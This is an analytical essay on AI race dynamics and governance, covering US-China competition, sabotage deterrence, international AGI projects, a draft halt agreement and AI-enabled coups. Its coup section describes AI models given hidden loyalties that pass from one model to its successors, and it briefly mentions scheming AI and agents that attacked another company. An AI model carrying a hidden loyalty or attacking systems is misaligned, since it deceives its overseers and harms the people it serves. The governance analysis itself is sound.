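Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company has given two main reasons for building some of the world's most capable models even though it thinks they may be very dangerous. The first is that some dangers appear only in highly capable systems, so safety researchers need to study such systems. The second is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic would rather have careful developers at the frontier, where they can influence governments and the rest of the industry, than leave the frontier to others.

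Musk founded another competitor, xAI, in 2023, partly because he distrusted the existing ones. The Future of Life Institute's index gives it an F.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, has complained that this way of thinking splits the AI safety community. He says one camp considers superintelligence inevitable and concludes that its own company or country had better build it.

Each new developer also adds its own risk. In the earlier example, five developers who fail independently have a total risk of 30.7 per cent. A sixth that is as careful as the best of them, with a risk of 2 per cent, raises the total to 32 per cent. To offset this, it only has to persuade the least careful developer to cut its risk from 20 to about 18.4 per cent. But if its arrival speeds up the race enough to raise each other developer's risk by a tenth, the total becomes 34.7 per cent.

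Anthropic can point to some helpful influence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies like its own within months. It is much harder to estimate how much Anthropic has sped up other developers, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have released, and when, if the employees who left to found Anthropic had gone to work at a university instead.

### Who would slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026) so that safety measures would have time to catch up (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026). Four months earlier, his company had been arguing for a longer lead over China. The two positions are consistent, because the purpose of a lead is to give the leader time to slow down, but Amodei was asking companies to slow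 down before they had built much of a lead.

President Donald Trump played down the calls for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and list his administration among the critics who oppose regulation for fear of losing ground to competitors. A government that thinks this way may never find a good moment to slow down, because a pause seems reckless while its lead is short, and going as fast as possible appears to be working once its lead is long.

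American companies also share the lead over China, so they would all have to slow down together to use it to gain time for safety. If Anthropic stopped for three months by itself, it would fall behind OpenAI and Google, and the American lead would hardly change. Amodei wrote in January that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI acting against its developers' wishes, and he thought legislation was the only solution.

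Some precautions slow development so little that a developer can take them without a lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from an estimate that America has ten times China's computing power. It puts the cost of the safety rules that campaigners were demanding at perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, which would still leave America with about 9.8 times as much. A long pause would cause more delay than any other precaution. The dominance strategy was designed to make such a pause possible, but the present lead is too short for one.

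Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that many kinds of safety research are much less useful to a developer that cannot stop. They borrow a model from Carlsmith, which compares the most capable AI a developer has built with the most capable AI it can handle safely. Researchers can test whether the developer is about to exceed that limit, but their warning helps little if nobody can halt the work. Racing also gives researchers less time to learn. If AI develops twice as fast, they have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

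Aschenbrenner could reply that he wants the leader to have a comfortable lead so that it can stop. But the leader has to race to get that lead. By the time it is far enough ahead, it may have spent years hiring people who are good at working fast, promising investors and voters that it will win, and putting off the research it needs to know when to stop.

### How rivals might respond

Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments will eventually realize this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that racing would be a terrible mistake.

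If China believed that an American superintelligence could disable its nuclear weapons, it would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid this:

- China does not realise what is at stake. But then China is not racing either, so America has no need to.
- America keeps the project secret, which would be very hard given its enormous demand for electricity, chips and researchers.
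- China expects to win and so sees no need to attack. But then the race is close, and the leader has no time to spend on safety.

If spies can steal the American model, China keeps up, but security good enough to stop them makes an attack more attractive.

Aschenbrenner saw this danger too. He expected "tremendous" incentives to strike first and hoped his deal would stop China from making a last desperate attack. But he would offer the deal once it was clear that America would win, when China would have the least to lose by attacking. An earlier offer would be safer, although China would have less reason to accept it.

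Researchers disagree about how likely a war of this kind is. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly attacked the leader, but the players were not risking their own cities, as real leaders would be. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful. They think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. They would expect war to become more likely if a rival's AI were obviously in the middle of an intelligence explosion. They also worry that a race would make a war over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely.

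The political scientist James Fearon thinks countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. If so, a country that fell behind would have less reason to attack, but the leader would also have no way to impose its terms.

Katzke and Futerman's other main argument is that AI would give its owner a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to keep up, which is also when developers are most likely to lose control of it. The dominance strategy therefore needs AI to improve fast enough for a small lead to overwhelm every rival, yet slowly enough for the leader to find and fix its mistakes.

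### Whether both sides would rather hold back

Supporters of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from this game and first subtract a point from the payoff when both sides race, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They then subtract a point from the payoff for racing alone, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. The table gives one country's payoff.

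| | Nobody races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about the prize too | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They conclude from the last row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the narrow sense that racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back. If the rival races, racing is better, so a country with even a slight doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

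Their stronger argument is that a country's behaviour affects what its rival does. Suppose the rival has a 50 per cent chance of holding back if America does, but only a 10 per cent chance if America races. With the payoffs in the last row, America's expected payoff is 1.5 from holding back and 1.2 from racing. If America had no influence on the rival, racing would be the better choice. The disagreement is therefore about whether China would be more likely to hold back if America did, which cannot be worked out from a table of payoffs.

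Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. The threshold is low because the example rewards mutual restraint so heavily, and it would rise to 50 per cent if mutual restraint were worth only 3.

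They also show how a sensible government could end up racing. Suppose America is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If America stops, it expects a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. If inspections could reduce the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent, America would stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

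All these models treat a country as a single person who cares about the country's survival. A president facing an election, or a party secretary who fears a coup, may care more about being the leader who won the race.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race to superintelligence: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, or humans could lose control of the winning AI. They think the United States risks provoking this race, because there is little evidence that China has already joined one.

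China has not imposed the secrecy and technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race, and its public statements and behavior do not suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers were publishing the parameters of many leading models. A country in a desperate race would be unlikely to give away its best models. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who found that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly relaxed its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

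Anthropic's paper describes a much more determined rival. It says the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, its army is buying commercial AI to coordinate drones, and some Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) also sees a barely controlled race between the United States and China, and another between companies.

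Much of this is compatible with what Rendall and colleagues say. A government can want better drones, cheaper factories and tighter censorship without trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. Anthropic itself reports that AI+, an important Chinese programme, aims to spread AI through the economy and the state. But public behaviour is limited evidence about a secretive government. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that they are describing what China does in public, and they cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

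Aschenbrenner did not think that China was racing in 2024, but he thought it safest to assume that its leaders would come to see the importance of AGI, and he wrote about what would happen when they did. *Against Aschenbrenner* replies that such predictions help bring about what they describe. If American officials announce that the winner will dominate everyone else, Chinese officials may hear this and decide to race as well.

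Several people who warn about China have money at stake. Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund that invests according to his predictions (Fortune, 2025), and Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. This does not make them wrong, and one person quoted by Fortune took the fund as a sign of how strongly Aschenbrenner believes what he wrote. But Rendall and colleagues note that industries with inside information and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before.

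Even if they are right about China's government, a Chinese company that is months behind, has no plan to beat America and gets an F for safety could still build a dangerous AI by accident. So the evidence about China's intentions weakens the case for racing against a hostile rival much more than the case for doing something about a careless one.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now head of Meta's work on AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They feared that officials in a race might accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. They wanted several countries to be able to stop whoever tried to get ahead, instead of helping one country to do so.

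They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a country would not try to build superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to disable the project with covert sabotage or cyberattacks or, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that threats of this kind would cost less than a race and be less likely to fail.

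MAIM has an advantage over the other plans for dealing with weak links because it doesn't require a careful developer to be in the lead or anyone to identify the careless projects. Countries would threaten any attempt to build superintelligence, but they can threaten only projects they can find. MAIM might restrain a government with an enormous data centre but might do nothing about a small company that later builds a dangerous model with better methods and cheaper chips.

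Three sets of critics questioned whether the threat would work:

- David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the proposal needed changes before it could deter anyone. Countries would need clear limits that their rivals could observe, and would have to set them well before AI began to improve itself quickly, since there might be no time to act afterwards.
- Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can afford to wait. Under MAIM, a country has to strike before its rival succeeds, which rewards acting early and on uncertain information.
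- Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that countries would find it hard to see how far a rival had got, or to do its project lasting damage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic but doubt that MAIM could last. As AI companies improve their security, perhaps with the help of AI, sabotage and hacking may stop working. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and a mistaken belief that a rival was training a superintelligence in some data centre could lead to nuclear war. The threat also won't deter leaders who think superintelligence is a fantasy, because they won't expect anyone to bomb a data centre over it.

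Even so, they think MAIM deserves further study as a way to gain time, especially if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close. A few extra years would be worth more than the months a dominance strategy can offer now, and all countries would get them at once. But each government would need to know what was happening inside the other's data centres, and would have to rely on spies unless the two sides agreed to inspections.

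## One international project or agreed limits on every developer

Governments first argued about inspections of this kind in 1946, over nuclear weapons. The United States was the only country with the bomb, but its scientists expected others to catch up within years. A team of American advisers concluded that inspections alone would not prevent an arms race, and wanted one international body to own all the dangerous work.

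### The atomic plan of 1946

The advisers' proposal became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied many of its ideas.

The main difficulty was that a country can use the same uranium and reactors for electricity or for bombs. If each country ran its own plants, inspectors would have to judge what every government intended to do with the material. They would usually know less about a plant than its engineers did, and few good scientists would want to do inspection work. Even countries that obeyed the rules would be close to having a bomb, so they would still fear each other.

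The advisers therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research with radioactive materials. Inspectors could recognise cheating much more easily under this arrangement, because a government running its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever its reason. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so a government that seized the ones on its territory would gain little and would alert everyone else.

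In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations. He added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. America would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first, and it refused to give up its veto. That December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

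Historians disagree about whether any version of the plan could have succeeded. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he had little reason to trust an authority in which America's friends would hold most of the votes. The order of the steps was also a problem, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines to foreigners and stop its weapons work while America still had bombs. A country that leads in AI would also have to decide whether to give up its advantage before or after its rivals accept controls.

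The world relied on inspections anyway. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recounts that 190 states joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and North Korea withdrew in 2003. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them. The advisers were right that inspections would not stop every country from building the weapons, but stopping most of them has been very valuable. Stopping most AGI developers would be much less valuable if a single failure anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe.

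AI chips pose the same difficulty as reactors, since people can use them to run a harmless model or to train a dangerous one. Only a few companies can make the best chips, which should make the chips easier to track than uranium ore. But developers need less computing power each year to build an AI of a given ability, while the minimum amount of uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same. Thieves can also copy a model, which they can't do with plutonium.

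A government that takes misalignment seriously has to fear its own AI project as well as its rival's, so it has a reason to accept limits even if it expects to win the race. Truman and Stalin had no such reason to limit nuclear weapons, because they did not have to worry that their own bombs would turn against them.

### Who would build AGI together

Several researchers have proposed bodies like the Atomic Development Authority for AGI. The closest to the 1946 plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. Its member states would ban everyone in the world but MAGIC from developing advanced AI, leave companies free to build narrower systems, and share the benefits among themselves. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately leave out how to get governments to agree to the ban and how to enforce it, though MAGIC would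 be just one more developer if the ban failed.

Yoshua Bengio instead proposed, in a 2023 article for the *Journal of Democracy*, a network of publicly governed, non-profit laboratories in several countries that would work together on safe AI and on defences against rogue AI. With several laboratories, the world would not be left defenceless if one had an accident or a government seized it.

Whether a network of laboratories is safer than a single one depends on how often its members can contain each other's failures. Suppose each laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous AI, and that they fail independently. If nobody can contain a failure, the total risk is 14.3 per cent for three laboratories, compared with 5 per cent for one. The network is safer if its members can contain more than about two-thirds of each other's failures. The laboratories would probably need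 different training methods to avoid failing together.

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the most detailed plan, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which includes a draft treaty. His model is Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites together. America held more than half of the votes at first, and the members later replaced their temporary agreement with a permanent one. MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, and members would have to replace it within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

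The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and votes later. The project would hire one or more companies to build the AGI.

America would have 52 per cent of the votes and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so America could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the other founders could therefore block a release they thought unsafe, even if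 America wanted it.

However, America could also block any major decision, and the draft treaty counts enforcement as one. If America broke the rules, it could veto its own punishment, which is what Baruch had wanted to prevent. MacAskill proposes physical safeguards against this. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. He admits that America might refuse the switches, so a milder alternative is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

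Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations (individual calculations) unless the project approved. They would also have to accept oversight to check that the model could not do much AI research by itself. Countries that stayed out could remain in good standing if they kept to the same limit and did not attack members. In return, they would get part of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with anyone outside these two groups.

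This gives outsiders a reason not to start a rival project, much as companies that share their profits give rivals less reason to race. China is the hardest case because it could join only as a minority shareholder in a project that America largely controls, and Stalin turned down a similar offer. If China refused and lost access to AI trade, it might put more effort into its own developers, who would then have even less contact with foreign safety researchers.

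MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from a project with no competitors being able to slow down for a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion, and from it being harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. He tentatively favours such a project but has become more hesitant since he first wrote the note. He now thinks that AI may improve its own software less dramatically than he expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

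### From pivotal acts to a worldwide halt

All these projects would still build AGI, so they help only if someone can build it safely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, no longer expects anyone to manage this in time.

In an April 2024 newsletter, MIRI said it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment and, by comparison, more hopeful about agreements between governments to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* had put policy and communications ahead of research. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, described the new aim as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

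MIRI's *The Problem* gives the reasoning behind this. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively. They expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, whether a democracy, a dictatorship or a private company builds it. On this view, there would be no point in helping the right people build it first, even for a pivotal act.

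If even the most careful developer would fail, differences in care between developers (step 3 of the weakest-link argument) hardly matter, and the case for a single careful project disappears. But one failure is still enough (step 4), so every developer has to stop.

As a first step, MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", the means to shut down advanced AI projects quickly. Governments would find out who is developing advanced AI, track the hardware, confine development to a few monitored places and agree in advance who gives the order to shut down. They might also want the switch for smaller emergencies, such as AI agents that get stuck in a loop and slow down the internet, so they could start building it before they agree that a halt is necessary. Building an off switch this way is closer to Critch's pivotal processes than to Yudkowsky's old example of burning all GPUs.

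### A draft agreement to stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two other researchers at MIRI, describes what a halt might involve. The United States and China would lead the agreement through a council that could later admit other powerful states. The aim would be for every country to join the agreement.

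Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would have banned that run. MacAskill's limit is a thousand times higher. It would let DeepSeek, one of the companies with an F for safety, train a model with 250 times as much computing power as R1 without approval.

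To enforce the limit, members would find the chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory and check how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An inspector who found a room full of unregistered chips would not have to prove what the owner was training. The Acheson–Lilienthal report applied the same reasoning to uranium mines.

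The number 16 makes sense because 16 H100s, running at half their top speed, would need about two years to complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would need about twelve days.

Limits on chips would not be enough by themselves, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a developer could in five years use a legal training run to build a model that would take 243 times as much computing power today. Progress can also come suddenly. One study estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

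Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research towards more capable general AI, as well as research that would make the agreement harder to verify. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. To enforce the ban, governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The ban is probably the hardest part of their plan to enforce, because a few researchers can work out a better training method on a whiteboard, without the town-sized electricity use that makes a data centre easier to detect.

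A country that stayed outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and then sanctions. If it still tried to build superintelligence, members could disrupt its work by other means. This arrangement resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, but countries would have agreed on the limits beforehand and could check on each other without relying only on spies.

The agreement would let people keep using existing AI, so the chips would remain. A country that left could start a large training run almost at once, and the others might have little time to stop it. If members destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they wanted to keep the benefits of current AI and thought strong verification would be enough.

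They also list the drawbacks of a halt. America would give up its lead, everyone would lose the benefits of better AI, inspections might expose secrets, and a government could abuse its new powers over chips and researchers. They thought the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it in late 2025, but did not expect them to. They suggest starting with transparency measures and building up in stages. Every year of delay makes the agreement harder to enforce, because better methods reduce the number of chips that a secret project needs.

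### How a halt would end

A government is unlikely to sign an agreement like this without knowing how it could end. Finke looked at international treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None had a clause that would end the treaty once its members had achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mostly covered what happens when a country wants to leave early.

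For AI, Finke assumes a limit on training that members raise step by step, and uses four standards to judge possible conditions for raising it. A condition should reflect how dangerous AI still is (accuracy), and everyone should be able to tell whether members have met it (verifiability). It should leave countries reasonably free to decide for themselves (sovereignty), and it helps if earlier treaties have used it successfully (precedent). The table gives some of Finke's ratings.

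| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| There have been no AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Safety research and society have made enough progress | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members have created one global project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

The last condition would turn a halt into a single project. Everyone outside it would still have to obey the limit, so the project would begin with no competitors and could spend as long as it needed on safety research. Scher and colleagues also mention a cautious, globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting their restrictions, alongside years of success in alignment research.

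But creating a project does not by itself make AI safer. As Finke points out, its leaders would still have to decide when it was safe to go further. Countries might also be reluctant to create a body that could become more powerful than any of them. If the agreement required a particular country to join before the halt could end, that country could prolong the halt by staying out, or demand large concessions for joining.

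Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If members could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. These terms would make the agreement easier to sign, but governments tired of waiting could let it end with alignment still unsolved. Scher and colleagues think a halt may have to last for decades.

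Under Finke's plan, a member could also leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement suddenly buying enough chips to catch up. Builders have completed a very large AI data centre in about four months, so a longer notice period might let the outsider overtake the members. The clause could be risky, though. The United States used a similar one in 2002 to leave a treaty with Russia that limited missile defences, and other countries still dispute North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

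### Raising the minimum

Governments could also let every developer continue but require more care from the least careful ones. A law might make companies test a model for dangerous abilities before using it internally, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on advanced AI includes some of these requirements. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the largest developers must publish a safety plan, follow it and report critical incidents. But developers write their own plans, so a careless company may write a weak one.

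Total risk often depends more on which developers a standard covers than on how strict it is. In the earlier example of five developers, a standard that affected only the worst one lowered the total risk from 30.7 to 17.7 per cent. A standard that halved the risk from each of the other four but did not apply to the worst would lower the total only to 25.5 per cent. A country that regulates only its own careful companies may therefore do little to reduce the total risk.

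Liability doesn't require anyone to identify the careless developer beforehand, but a company cannot pay for a global catastrophe. To deal with this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If an accident had a 1 per cent chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage, the developer would owe 10 billion dollars on top of damages for the actual harm. Judges would need some way to estimate that probability, and many companies could not pay such a sum. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would want to inspect a company before covering it.

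Safety researchers can help without any new law by making precautions easy to adopt. In 1959 Volvo let other carmakers use its patent for the three-point seat belt. The belt cost little and did not make their cars slower. If an AI company publishes a better way to detect scheming, with software that works on other companies' models, even careless rivals may use it.

This will not work for every precaution. Some are inherently burdensome, such as waiting six months to study a worrying result. A company that does not believe in a danger may also ignore a method for reducing it, even one that takes no extra time or money. And if MIRI is right about alignment, nobody has a method for making superintelligence safe, even a burdensome one.

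### Developers that an agreement would miss

The table shows how four of these approaches would deal with the developers that are hardest to reach.

| Approach | Countries that refuse to join | Secret projects | Open-weight models already published |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's project | Rewards for keeping to the limit, no AI trade for others | A large one would need many chips, which only members could buy | No restrictions |
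| Scher and colleagues' halt | Export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption | Chip tracking, inspections and interviews | People may use them but not train them further on a large scale |
| Minimum standards | Apply only to companies that want to do business with members | Rarely apply to work that nobody reports | Can bind the publisher but few later users |
| Cheap safety methods | Free for them to use | Free for them to use | Help mainly with new versions |

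A partial halt could be worse than none. Scher and colleagues think that if America stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

By halting, the careful developers would also lose some of their ability to contain a careless one. In the earlier example where the worst of five developers was far behind, the others could contain 90 per cent of its failures, and the total risk was 10.5 per cent. If those four stopped and the worst carried on until it overtook them, they would no longer have stronger AI to contain its failures. The total risk could then rise to 20 per cent, the risk from the worst developer alone. A halt among careful developers therefore needs some way to stop the others, such as export controls, which might keep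 them from buying enough chips.

Countries that sign can also cheat. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Russia's president Boris Yeltsin later acknowledged it. An AI agreement with inspections would be harder to cheat on, but a government could use its army and spies to hide a project better than a company could. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the halt and building superintelligence themselves.

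No agreement can recall an open-weight model. DeepSeek published R1's parameters, and OpenAI published those of gpt-oss-120B, which it trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. People all over the world therefore already have copies of models that the draft agreement would forbid anyone to make. These models cannot destroy the world, but a dangerous model could not be recalled either. This is a good reason to stop before someone publishes a model that could cause a catastrophe without further training. After that, governments would have to control who runs AI as well as who trains it, which would mean watching far more people.

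### Talks in late 2026

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and resumed them in 2026, but neither has agreed to limit what its developers may train. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September that the two countries had just held a dialogue on AI. Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi finished a summit in Washington that produced no major breakthroughs, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The presidents did agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another round of talks in November.

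Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly about serious incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

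The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement would not affect a company that loses control of a model it is testing.

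The incident channel could help with containment. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, another American company. If a Chinese company's agents attacked an American hospital, a quick and honest message from Beijing could save days and might prevent retaliation. But a government can only pass on a warning if its companies report their accidents to it.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent also said American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Roytburg describes China as using open-source AI to win over the rest of the world, which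 gives it its own reason to resist limits on open-weight models.

The United Nations has moved slowly as well. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting for governments to discuss it, but neither can stop anyone from training a model. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will probably spend much of their time on tariffs.

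## Risks that a single project creates

If governments agreed to leave AGI to one project, the least careful developer would no longer be a worry. But the few people running the project would control the most capable AI in the world, and no competitor could expose them, overtake them or protect anyone from them. They might use the AI to seize power. Even if they didn't, an honest mistake could affect everybody.

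### How a small group could stage a coup

A coup usually needs many helpers. Soldiers have to follow the plotters' orders, officials have to keep the government working, and most other people have to keep going to work. Any of them can refuse, which gives ordinary people some power even over a dictator. Employees can restrain a company in the same way. In 2018, 4,000 Google employees petitioned against the use of their technology in autonomous warfare, and the managers gave up a military contract (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, 2022).

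Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could do the work a coup normally needs helpers for, so a tiny group, or even one person, could stage one, including in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only the leader. This is most dangerous in an army, because robots and drones would carry out an order that soldiers might refuse. In a government department, loyal AI systems could spy on the leader's opponents and censor them. Strikes would achieve little afterwards if AI did most of the work. The leader might not need to hide this, since a president could argue that military machines must obey their commander-in-chief.

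An AI could also have a hidden loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve its users and obey the law but secretly works for one person. It resembles a scheming AI, except that somebody gave it the hidden goal on purpose. The head of an AI project could do this without any other human knowing, by telling the AI systems that do the project's research to build the loyalty into the next model. That model would help build the same loyalty into its successors, until one of them controlled an army's robots.

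Leaders could keep the best AI for themselves, perhaps by claiming that security required it. If that AI surpassed human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, they could use it to develop new weapons or take over the army's existing robots. They might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

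A single project makes exclusive access much easier. If five companies have similar models, an executive who secretly keeps the best one is perhaps a few months ahead, but with only one project, nobody else has anything comparable. Hidden loyalties also become harder to find, because there are no rival engineers with the skill and motive to look for them.

### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. AI systems that do research should also refuse to insert hidden loyalties into models or bypass security. Several independent groups should examine each model for such loyalties, and the security rules should apply to senior executives as well as junior staff. Developers should disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and give several groups access to their best systems.

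Governments would make these measures compulsory, buy military AI from several suppliers, and ensure that no one person could command enough of it to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues advise governments not to centralise AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

In mid-2025 the American military signed AI contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Lawfare describes using several suppliers as protection against any single failure. It also makes it harder for one chief executive to build a secret loyalty into every military system. It offers less protection against a president who openly demands obedience from all four companies.

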